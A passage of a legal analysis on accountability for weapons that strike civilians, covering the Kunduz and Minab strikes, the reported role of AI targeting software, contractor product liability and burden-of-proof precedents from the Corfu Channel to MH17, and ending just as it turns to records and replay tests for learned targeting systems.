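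On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The gunship was an AC-130, a large aircraft whose crew aims its guns at the ground. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) recounts that the insurgents were in a different building. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said in November 2015 that the aircraft's targeting system had at first pointed to an open field. The crew therefore looked for a building that matched the description they had received, and chose the hospital. When the system later pointed to the correct building, they did not rely on it, much as the crew of the Vincennes had better information from their equipment than they used.

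The Pentagon's report described many errors, and the armed forces disciplined 16 people administratively but prosecuted nobody. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the lack of criminal charges "simply put, inexplicable". Opinio Juris explained it by saying that the killings were accidental, so in criminal law they were reckless or negligent, not purposeful. This explains why a charge of intentionally attacking civilians would have been difficult, but not why nobody faced a court martial for dereliction, which requires no such purpose.

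### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts of the dead go as high as 175. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there at the time. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Guard's navy had stopped using the school building some years earlier.

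The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) cites an analysis by the investigative group Bellingcat that identified an American Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a target people have set. People, not the weapons, chose or approved the targets for both the missiles at Minab and the gunship at Kunduz.

Software may have influenced that approval. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that the American and Israeli militaries were both using Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether artificial intelligence or other technical tools had caused the error. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

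In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the officials involved said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on artificial intelligence had contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline names only AI as the cause, though it was one of four contributing factors. The title of the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* likewise presents Palantir's software as the origin of the strike, although the article's summary also lists bad intelligence and old images.

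If an analyst had recorded the building as military years earlier and Maven passed that record on, the software worked as it should on wrong data, which would be neither a malfunction in the strict sense nor a learned targeting error. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026) raises the possibility that software "laundered" a decade-old misclassification into an approved target by making an old entry look like a new finding. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify a target covers every stage at which such software is involved, including the classification of objects. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in Minab a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The term "semi-autonomous" fits the way people may have approved the target better than it fits the missile.

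For criminal guilt, the most important report is Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), which relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, though the claim came from an American network. If the claim is true, those commanders were in a similar position to the commander with three reports about the drone. However, a general warning about old intelligence is weaker evidence of guilt than a warning that this building had become a school.

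### How the UN mission reasoned

A fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 reported on 17 September 2026 that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the neighbouring compound, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This finding rules out the kind of explanation Israel gave for Nuseirat, where the military said a munition had missed.

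The mission cited civil society organisations it considered credible, which thought the attackers had most likely aimed at a school because they failed to verify the target, including by relying on outdated intelligence. The mission itself described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence". It concluded that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*), and found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone writes that the United States intentionally targeted the building, which is accurate as long as it doesn't imply that the attackers knew there were children inside.

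This reasoning follows the wider standard that the ICTY applied to Galić. It would face serious difficulties under Article 30, where recklessness is not enough. A trial at the ICC is unlikely anyway, because the United States is not a member and neither was Iran when the war began. Even under the wider standard, a criminal court can convict only a person, and the mission's conclusion concerns the state of mind of "the US". One officer might have seen the database warning, an analyst might have noticed a playground in a recent image, and a third person might have approved the strike knowing neither fact. Together they would have had enough information to recognise the risk, but perhaps none of them would have been reckless individually.

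Lawyers disagree about how strong the case is. Kumar argued in April that the attack might be criminal if recklessness led to it, even though American leaders denied that they would intentionally strike a school (*Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, 2026). Rona thought the UN fact-finding mission could have said more to make its case convincing (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026). Trumbull doubts that the law of armed conflict can give the public the clarity it wants straight after an attack that kills civilians (*The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, 2026). Clarity is even harder to provide if the attacker keeps its findings secret, because so much depends on what particular people knew.

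Lawyers, Guns & Money considers Article 92 a more realistic route than a war crimes charge, because prosecutors would only have to prove that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. They would still need to identify that person. Anyone who ignored a warning they had a duty to check would be an obvious candidate, but an analyst whose team had been halved by staffing cuts might have a reasonable defence.

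The American government has revealed little. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that investigators had interviewed service members involved but the results remained unpublished. Shalev reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply, and the White House dismissed its findings.

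By mid-September the administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the Pentagon's findings. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for legislators to ask defence officials about artificial intelligence in targeting and the safeguards for civilians. That month Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum published a two-part legal analysis. The first part considered whether the strike violated the law of war, and the second, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, considered American accountability. By early December, no criminal charge or disciplinary measure against anyone involved in the strike appears to have become public.

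## When does the manufacturer or software supplier answer?

An armed force that calls a fatal strike a malfunction is usually defending the people who fired the weapon, but in civil product law an unexplained malfunction can be evidence against the manufacturer. American judges have nonetheless given weapons makers several defences, one of which applies more readily to a learned targeting error than to a broken part.

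### The malfunction doctrine

In most American product cases, the injured person has to identify a specific defect. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the case law, describes an exception called the malfunction doctrine. A jury may infer that a product was defective when sold, without knowing what the defect was, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. The idea comes from an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by who could not find out why it fell.

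The doctrine has limits, as the Third Circuit's *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026) shows. Millentine Coates said the airbags in her 2002 Ford had gone off by themselves in 2016 and caused her crash. The judges would not let her use the doctrine because the car and its airbag controller had survived. Her own expert had recommended taking the controller apart, but nobody did. The judges acknowledged that other courts disagree about whether the product must be lost or destroyed for the doctrine to apply. They added that after 14 years, three owners and several repairs, a jury could only guess whether any defect dated from the original sale.

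Claimants have also tried to use the doctrine in cases involving complicated machines. Beglinger (2019) describes a patient who sued the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot after his surgeons finished the operation with traditional instruments.

The doctrine might not apply to a drone that explodes, even though the explosion destroys the evidence. The maker will have an identical copy of the drone's software, and a judge who followed *Coates* might expect the victims' families to examine it. Weapons also hit the wrong people for many reasons besides defects. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the Idaho Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply the doctrine to a known risk that could occur even when the product performed as intended. A company that had told the army about a 1 per cent error rate could argue that a strike on a water tank was such a risk.

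### The European presumption

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies first supply or put into service in the Union after 8 December 2026. Courts must presume a product was defective if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The maker can rebut this presumption.

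The directive does not define "malfunction". A drone that falls onto a street because a hinge snapped would probably qualify, but one that flies normally but to the wrong tank might not. Two other presumptions could help more with errors a system learned in training. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence the court has ordered it to produce. It must also do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

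The directive appears to cover military products. It applies to all movable goods and to software, and it excludes nuclear accidents and non-commercial open-source software but not weapons. The law firm White & Case (2025) includes defence and military systems in its discussion of product liability in high-security sectors.

The directive may still apply to few wartime deaths. It does not cover a drone that a company builds and sells entirely outside the Union. If a European drone killed people abroad, a court would first have to decide whether European product law governed their families' claims, and then apply a definition of defect based on the safety that people are entitled to expect. People filling containers at a water tank could reasonably expect a weapon not to target them by mistake, even though nobody expects it to be safe for its intended target.

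If a claim got that far, the maker could not reduce what it owed the families by showing that the army had also been careless. It could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A maker that still controls its software is also responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

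### The helicopter hatch

In 1983 David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned when he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. A jury found for the father, but an appeals court reversed the verdict, according to Arnold & Porter's *Covering the Contractors* (2017), a paper for an institute of the US Chamber of Commerce.

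In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court defined the government contractor defence. A supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The Court reasoned that nobody can sue the government for choosing a military design, and that suing the company that carried out the choice would challenge the same decision.

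The defence does not cover everything an army buys. The justices gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. State law can still require the maker to add a safety feature, because the maker can do so and still fulfil the contract. The Fifth Circuit denied the defence to an engineering firm sued over flooding in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, because the government's specifications for the firm's work were not precise enough.

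### The makers of Aegis and the Maverick

Relatives of some of those who died on Iran Air flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that had worked on Aegis, the combat system of the Vincennes. They argued that defects in the design of Aegis had contributed to the crew's mistake. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The government was immune because Congress has not allowed suits over combat in wartime. The companies had no such immunity, but the court held that the same law barred the claims against them.

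The judges gave three reasons for keeping negligence law out of combat. Fear of lawsuits could make troops too cautious, it would be odd to compensate a few victims of carelessness when war deliberately harms so many people, and few Americans would want to punish their own troops for defending themselves. None of these reasons applies easily to an engineer designing a display in peacetime. The judges protected the companies by reasoning that neither the military nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force.

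The judges stressed that the airliner had taken off from a joint civilian and military airport, flown near a combat zone and failed to communicate its civilian status. The airliner did send an identification code, but of a type that military aircraft also use. The relatives never had a chance to prove their claim about the design, even though the navy's own inquiry had recommended changes to the displays.

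On 29 January 1991, during the Gulf War, an American aircraft fired a Maverick missile that hit an armoured vehicle and killed US Marines. The families of six of them sued the missile's manufacturer, alleging a manufacturing defect, in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1993). *Boyle* had dealt only with design defects, and lower courts were left to work out whether its protection went further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*.

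The judge dismissed the case before the families could gather evidence from Hughes. He held that federal law barred such suits over sophisticated weapons with no civilian equivalent, and over deaths in combat generally. He also accepted the government's claim that the necessary evidence was secret and thought courts should not judge how the military treats its own soldiers in war.

Investigators might have found the cause in this case. The government had recovered part of the missile, and a former Hughes manager said its serial number could be used to trace the missile's manufacturing history. But the judge thought the families would also need secret design data. He noted that Mavericks hit their targets 90 per cent of the time, and found it plausible that the government had approved a defect that killed the Marines. On that reasoning, a company could use an accepted failure rate to defend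 itself even when its customer would not reveal what it had accepted.

Missiles are sometimes manufactured with defects. In 1988 the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported on four navy missile systems, including the Harpoon, and found defects in all four, meaning that missiles failed in some respect to meet the contract specifications.

### What changed in April 2026

In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor blew himself up at Bagram, a US base in Afghanistan. The explosion killed five people and badly injured a soldier, Winston Hencely, who had confronted him. The army blamed Fluor above all, for failing to supervise the man as its contract required. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit against Fluor because it arose from combat.

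On 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. The majority held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only if the government directed it to do the very thing that the suit challenges, and that working in a war zone is not enough. Even if a federal interest in combat can block a suit, the conduct at issue must reasonably count as the military's own conduct or decision. Hencely can now pursue his case, but he still has to prove it.

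The ruling removes much of the support for the idea in *Bentzlin* that any claim arising from combat must fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone Are Not Preempted*, it also overrides the tests that other federal appeal courts had used. A company that fitted cracked lenses, contrary to its contract, would find it harder to defend itself on the ground that the drone crashed in a war.

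What remains of *Koohi* is less clear. Fluor supplied services, not weapons, and the victim was an American soldier whom nobody in the US military had targeted. A weapons maker could still argue that it owed no duty to people hit in an attack. The families of the four people at the water tank could reply that the army had directed force at a depot, not at them. *Hencely* also did not limit the government's power to keep weapon designs secret. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that such suits could expose sensitive documents and have juries judge commanders' decisions. That concern is more serious in a suit over a missile than in one over the supervision of a man in a vehicle yard.

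### What kind of defect is a learned error?

American product law defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design, which is almost the strict meaning of "malfunction". A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The examples of the drone that attacks fuel tanks divide up roughly as follows:

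| What went wrong | Likely defect | Would *Boyle* protect the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| The factory fitted a cracked lens | Manufacturing | Probably not, because the drone did not meet the specifications |
| A programmer typed 0.09 instead of 0.90 in every copy | Arguably either kind | No, if the specifications required 0.90 |
| A lorry raised a water tank's score | Design | Perhaps, depending on what the army approved |
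| The maker retrained the network without approval | Design | Probably not, because the new version differs from the approved one |
| The army ordered attacks on all "storage tanks" | Perhaps none | The maker may not need it |

If the lorry error is a defect, it is a design defect, because every copy of the network has it. The families would have to propose a better design, such as a network trained on more photographs of water tanks with lorries beside them. Their experts might have to retrain the network to show that this would have worked. The maker could reply that the new version missed more fuel tanks or made some other mistake more often.

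A component supplier is further removed from the failure. Nvidia describes the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone as a general-purpose consumer product. Under the European Union directive, the maker of a faulty component can be liable, but not if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions that product's manufacturer gave the component maker. A computer that correctly runs someone else's badly trained network may not be defective.

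The supplier of that network is in a different position, because the network selected the wrong tank. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the directive's opening explanations, which count software as a product however a company supplies it, but do not count information as one. If a targeting program correctly passed on an army's outdated record of a building, as may have happened before the Minab strike, its supplier could argue that only the information was wrong.

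### Did the army approve the lorry?

Suppose the army's contract required a wrong-target rate below 1 per cent, the company's network passed the test, and an official approved it. The question would then be whether the government had approved "reasonably precise specifications" for a network that attacks water tanks when lorries are beside them.

The company could argue that the design was precise enough, because the army received a finished network with millions of fixed weights. Officials knew that the network would make mistakes and accepted an error rate of 1 per cent. A claim that this rate was too high would challenge the government's decision, which *Boyle* protects.

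But the army decided nothing about lorries. Like the air conditioner contract, its contract specified a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. The company could have added the missing photographs and still met the 1 per cent limit. *Hencely* strengthens this argument because its test is whether the government directed the very thing at issue. So approval of a test result should protect the company from claims about the agreed error rate, but not from claims about errors the army never considered. The company's defence would be stronger if the army had chosen the training photographs or had insisted on a lower threshold to miss fewer fuel tanks.

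What each side knew could also decide the outcome. The company would lose the defence if its engineers had noticed the lorry's effect and failed to warn of it. They could not have warned of an effect they had never looked for, so the rule gives a company some reason not to study its own network too closely.

The army may learn of a defect after the purchase. In a case about replacement parts, the U.S. Court of Appeals considered whether the defence protects a supplier when the government approves a design, later learns that it is defective, and then orders more parts anyway. If reordering with that knowledge counts as approval, an army that bought more of the same drones after its operators' third report would have approved the lorry error. The company would then have a stronger defence against the next family's claim than against the first family's.

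### When could a developer be prosecuted?

The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so it could not convict a company. An engineer who did not launch the weapon would most likely face a charge of assisting someone else's crime. Under the Rome Statute, an accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, though knowledge can be enough for someone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime. Either way, somebody must have committed or attempted a war crime. If the operator honestly believed that the drone would hit the depot, there may be no crime for the engineer to have assisted.

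A developer who knowingly trained a weapon to attack civilians would be much easier to prosecute. But the code in the Zaporizhzhia drone does not alone show whether the developer knew the drones were meant for ordinary petrol stations.

Ordinary criminal law may apply to carelessness in training a network, even though it is not a war crime. An engineer who faked test results could face a fraud charge, and in some countries a grossly negligent one could face a manslaughter charge. But prosecutors might find, as they could over Minab, that no single person knew enough to be guilty.

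### Should suppliers pay?

Suppliers often have the best chance of preventing errors that a network learns in training, because they know how they trained and tested it. They may also be the only party a victim can sue, since governments are often immune. After *Hencely*, the VFW (2026), an American veterans' organisation, welcomed the restored legal route for service members harmed by contractors.

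The judge in *Bentzlin* gave many of the arguments against holding manufacturers liable. A company adds the cost of lawsuits to its prices, so the government pays in the end, and some firms may refuse to make a weapon. Fear of liability could also slow production when soldiers urgently need equipment. In his view, the government can discipline its suppliers better than juries can, by ending contracts or prosecuting serious misconduct.

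Suppliers do seem likely to pass on the cost. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence contractors would reconsider their prices after *Hencely*. But higher prices can also be useful. If a badly tested drone costs more because its maker expects to pay for its failures, the army has a reason to buy a better one. The argument about urgency also fit *Bentzlin* poorly, since the judge himself noted that, as far as anyone knew, the equipment used in the Gulf War dated from peacetime.

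The argument that governments will discipline suppliers is more convincing when a weapon kills the government's soldiers or damages its citizens' homes. Denmark, for example, pursued McDonnell Douglas after one of the company's Harpoon missiles destroyed Danish cottages. An army has less reason to pursue the company that trained its drone when the drone kills foreign villagers, especially if a lawsuit would reveal that the army's own officers had ignored three reports.

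Making suppliers pay for everything would create a different problem, because a company cannot stop a commander from sending its drone to a district where nobody has tested it, and an army that never had to pay might take less care. It makes more sense to hold suppliers liable for what they controlled, such as poor training data, test failures they hid and updates they released without approval. The army would answer for the error rate it accepted and for where it sent the drone. This division would still be hard to apply to the water tank case, because the company left out the photographs and the army kept flying the drone after three warnings.

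## Who has to prove what went wrong?

The families of the four people who died at the water tank can easily prove that a drone hit it. Proving why is much harder, because the army and its supplier hold most of the records that would show whether a hinge snapped, the network misidentified the tank or an officer ignored a warning. If nobody outside the army can find the cause, the outcome of the case may depend on who has to prove it and how strong the proof must be.

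### The burden in three kinds of case

In a criminal trial, prosecutors have to prove guilt. Article 66 of the Rome Statute requires judges at the International Criminal Court to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt before they convict, and Article 67 bars them from holding the accused's silence against them. An operator who says a drone malfunctioned does not have to prove it. If the evidence leaves a realistic possibility that a jammed control flap caused the deaths, prosecutors have to rule it out. But an unsupported claim of malfunction need not raise a reasonable doubt.

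In a claim between states, the party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it, so who has to prove a malfunction depends on why the army raises it. If the victims' state alleges that the army took too few precautions and the army answers that the weapon malfunctioned, the army is only denying the allegation, which the victims' state still has to prove. If the army pleads force majeure as a defence, it has to prove the malfunction. The standard of proof also varies. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission required "clear and convincing evidence", which lawyers usually consider a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ICJ has no single formula, but it has demanded more certainty for graver accusations.

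In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights required proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. But unlike ICC judges, its judges could draw inferences from the other side's silence.

| Type of case | Who has to prove it | How strong the proof must be | Can silence count against the accused party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial at the ICC | The prosecutors | Beyond reasonable doubt | No |
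| Claim between states | Usually the party that relies on the fact | Varies with the tribunal and the accusation | Yes |
| European human rights case | Usually the applicant | Beyond reasonable doubt | Yes, and failing to investigate can be a separate violation |

Product law sometimes presumes a defect when a product obviously malfunctions, but none of these courts presumes that an army was at fault just because its weapon went astray.

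### A missile without fragments

On 16 October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. Iran sued, and the United States argued that it had acted in self-defence. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice (2003) held that the United States had to prove that Iran had fired the missile, even though Iran had brought the case.

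The United States could not prove that Iran had fired the missile. Nobody had recovered fragments of it. Fragments from earlier attacks pointed to a Chinese-made type that Iran was said to be firing, but the judges called that evidence "suggestive, but no more". They found the satellite images of the alleged launch area too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer stated ten years later that he had watched a missile pass overhead, but he had seen neither the launch nor the impact, and the Arabic version of his statement left out the missile's direction. The United States also cited shipping publications that blamed Iran. The judges replied that many reports may come from one source and would then be worth no more than that source.

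Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile. The International Court of Justice did not have to decide which country was responsible, because the case against Iran was too weak. It reached a similar result for the Samuel B. Roberts, an American warship that struck a mine in April 1988. Mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those of mines on a captured Iranian vessel. The court considered this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because both Iran and Iraq were laying mines.

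These rulings make it hard to prove a case with only a drone's debris, particularly if its parts are sold worldwide. Proof is easier when an armed force admits that it fired the weapon, as Israel did at Nuseirat, but the force usually knows far more than the victims about why the weapon missed.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

Judges can make some allowance for such an imbalance, as the International Court of Justice did in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found a recently laid minefield there.

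Albania suggested that someone might have laid this minefield after the explosions, which would mean that older mines had caused them. But the British navy had swept the channel in October 1944 and checked it twice in early 1945. For Albania to be right, all these sweeps must have missed at least two mines of the right type, and two ships must then have struck them close together on the same day. The judges found this "too improbable to be accepted".

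Britain still could not show who had laid the mines. It alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help, and called a witness who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two of the ships. The judges held that such a serious charge required more certainty. Britain's last argument was that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it.

The International Court of Justice held that a state's control of its waters neither proves that it knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof. But that control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

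Some of the evidence came from Albania's own behaviour. It had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards British cruisers there. After the minefield was discovered, it protested about the British minesweeping but not about the mines, and unlike Greece it opened no inquiry. The nearest mine had been 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. The judges sent experts to the coast to test what a lookout could have noticed. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts had a small blacked-out ship sail past while they watched from a monastery where Albania had kept a lookout post. They could hear its motor 1,800 metres away and see it up to about 1,900 metres away. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

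In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, Krylov doubted that indirect evidence could make one state responsible to another, and thought this evidence was not good enough for a case that affected a state's honour. Honour is a weak reason to ignore evidence, but several plausible inferences can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The night experiment was valuable because it tested one of those inferences.

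### The bombs on Ayder School

Fifty-five years later, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission cited the Corfu judgment in a case about stray bombs. On 5 June 1998, Eritrea sent four aircraft, one after another, to attack Mekele, a city in northern Ethiopia whose airport housed military aircraft. The first strafed the airport, and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. At about five in the afternoon, the third dropped its cluster bombs over Ayder School and the surrounding neighbourhood, seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia said these bombs killed 53 civilians, including 12 schoolchildren, and wounded 185.

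Eritrea admitted that its third aircraft had hit the Ayder neighbourhood, but called this an accident. It said that the pilot had aimed at anti-aircraft defences at least four kilometres away, that the bomb-release computer had the right settings, and that the pilot had reported hitting the target. Eritrea also said that the fourth aircraft, which arrived about an hour later, had bombed the airport. Ethiopia replied that the fourth had hit Ayder as well, and that two such errors in a row could not be an accident.

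The commission accepted that there had been two strikes. One witness had seen the first and been injured in the second, and video, hospital records and a Reuters article supported the testimony. But the commission was not convinced that Eritrea had meant to bomb civilians. Although it acknowledged the "long odds" against two identical errors, it reasoned that Eritrea had few aircraft, urgently needed them against Ethiopia's stronger air force, and had nothing to gain from starting an exchange of air raids on towns.

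The errors might also have been connected. Eritrea's crews were inexperienced and could have loaded both computers with the same wrong data. Or the third pilot might have released the bombs too early, perhaps to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and the fourth might have aimed at the smoke.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission could not determine which of these had happened, but it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. Two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, and the Commission took this as clear evidence of "a lack of essential care". It did not criticise the choice of the airport or of cluster bombs, or the use of beginners, since Eritrea had hardly anyone else.

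Afterwards, the deputy commander of Eritrea's air force questioned only the third pilot, who had been on a first mission, and nobody inspected either aircraft's computer. Eritrea then refused to identify the pilots to the commission. Because Eritrea held or could have obtained all the critical information, the commission drew inferences against it, which reinforced the finding on precautions. The commission left damages for later and delivered its final awards in August 2009, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*. MyJoyOnline reported that these awards put a monetary value on the harm at the school.

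Missing records count for more once the claimant has proved something that needs explaining. Ethiopia proved that two aircraft dropped bombs at Ayder, kilometres from any target Eritrea admitted to. In the same 2004 award, Ethiopia lost its claims over artillery fire along the front, although Eritrea had offered no detailed rebuttal, because Ethiopia had not shown where the legitimate targets were or what the gunners had aimed at.

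### One error or two?

Victims of autonomous weapons are likely to repeat Ethiopia's argument about the odds. The commission did no such calculation, but invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose that each of the two aircraft sent to bomb the airport has a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Ayder neighbourhood by mistake. If they err independently, the chance that both will do so is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500, which is low enough to suggest more than accident.

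Accidents would produce a double hit in only one pair of raids in 2,500, but the chance that a given double hit was an accident could be much higher, because deliberate attacks on schools may be rare too. Suppose that, judging by motive alone, one pair of raids in 1,000 would be a deliberate attack on the neighbourhood, and that such an attack would always hit it twice. A million pairs of raids would then include 1,000 deliberate double hits and about 400 accidental ones. About 71 per cent of double hits would be deliberate, which leaves plenty of reasonable doubt.

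The result changes greatly if the errors have a common cause:

| How the two errors are related | Chance of both by accident | Chance that a double hit was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 1 in 2,500 | 71% |
| If one aircraft errs, the other does so half the time | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| If one aircraft errs, the other always does | 1 in 50 | 5% |

Two drones that run the same network and see much the same scene are close to the case in the last row. Ten strikes on water tanks in an afternoon are then hardly better evidence of intent than one strike, just as the shipping publications in the Oil Platforms case might all have been repeating a single report. The ten strikes are, however, strong evidence of a shared defect in the software, or of a shared mistake in its settings or orders.

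Repetition over a longer period is different, because error reports have time to arrive. When the reports arrived may therefore matter more than the number of strikes. Repeated strikes on water tanks would also point towards intent if tests showed that the software did not normally mistake them for fuel tanks, because someone would then probably have told the drones to attack the water tanks.

### Flight MH17

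On 17 July 2014 a Buk anti-aircraft missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had supplied the missile and its launcher. Either a member of the launcher's Russian crew or a separatist had fired the missile. The judges did not need to determine which, because the acts of both were attributable to Russia.

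In November 2022 a criminal court in The Hague had ruled out an accidental launch, because firing a Buk takes a trained crew and a set series of steps. It concluded that someone had meant to hit the aircraft, though most likely believing it was military. (The same reasoning would be harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, since nobody has to do anything at the moment it attacks.) The European judges accepted this finding. They did not decide whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the duty of distinction, because the question would matter only if someone showed that this mistake had been reasonable.

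They looked instead at what the crew had done to check the target. According to Dutch government evidence that Russia never contested, the launcher's radar could recognise friendly military aircraft but labelled everything else an enemy, including airliners. A crew using the launcher without the rest of the Buk system therefore needed another way to identify aircraft, and only Russia knew whether this crew had one.

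Russia refused to give investigators information about the crew, saying there was no evidence of its involvement. It also refused to let a Dutch magistrate question the commander of the brigade concerned, citing military confidentiality and state secrets, and it took no part in the final stage of the case at the European Court of Human Rights. The court inferred from the evidence and Russia's silence that nobody had made any other checks. It held that the attack was indiscriminate and violated the passengers' right to life. It also held that Russia had failed to protect them by placing such a launcher where airliners were still flying. These findings did not depend on a malfunction, because the launcher's labels could not protect an airliner even when the launcher worked.

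The judges found further violations in what Russia did afterwards. Its inquiries were piecemeal and seemed intended to shift the blame to Ukraine, and the defence ministry that announced the results was not independent. Investigators asked for radar data in October 2014 but did not receive it in readable form until August 2017, and then only in part. The ministry also presented satellite images that turned out to be from different dates than it had stated. A government can therefore lose a human rights case because of how it behaved after a strike, even if nobody establishes the cause.

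Criminal investigators had no such alternative. The Hague court convicted a Russian national, Dubinsky, of murder, but the international team investigating the launcher's crew and their superiors suspended its work in February 2023 because it had gone as far as it reasonably could without Russian cooperation.

The same court cannot hear claims against Russia over more recent Russian strikes, including those that hit flight 8243 and killed people in Zaporizhzhia, because its jurisdiction over Russia covers only events up to 16 September 2022.

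### Records and replay tests

For a learned targeting system, investigators need at least five kinds of record:

| Record | What it can help to show |
|---|---|
| Sensor log, with times, positions and the state of the motor and controls | What the drone detected and whether a part failed |
| Software and model version | Whether the drone carried the version that officials had approved |
| Training and test data | Whether engineers had included water tanks with lorries, and what the testers found |
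| Thresholds and other settings | Whether someone had entered 0.09 instead of 0.90 |
| Orders, manuals and error reports | What people told the drone to attack and what they knew about its mistakes |

Bo and colleagues report that the British and American governments expect such records to make investigations easier. The British government has argued that records should also show who judged a system suitable for a particular operation. Automatic records have an advantage over memory. Several of the Vincennes's crew remembered an aircraft descending, but the ship's tapes showed that it had not.

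Records alone may not explain why a network chose a target. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* warns that the opacity of such systems makes it harder to find the root cause of a failure. A replay test, which runs the recorded sensor data through a copy of the software, partly gets around this problem. The law seems to have no settled procedure for replay tests, but a sensible test could go as follows.

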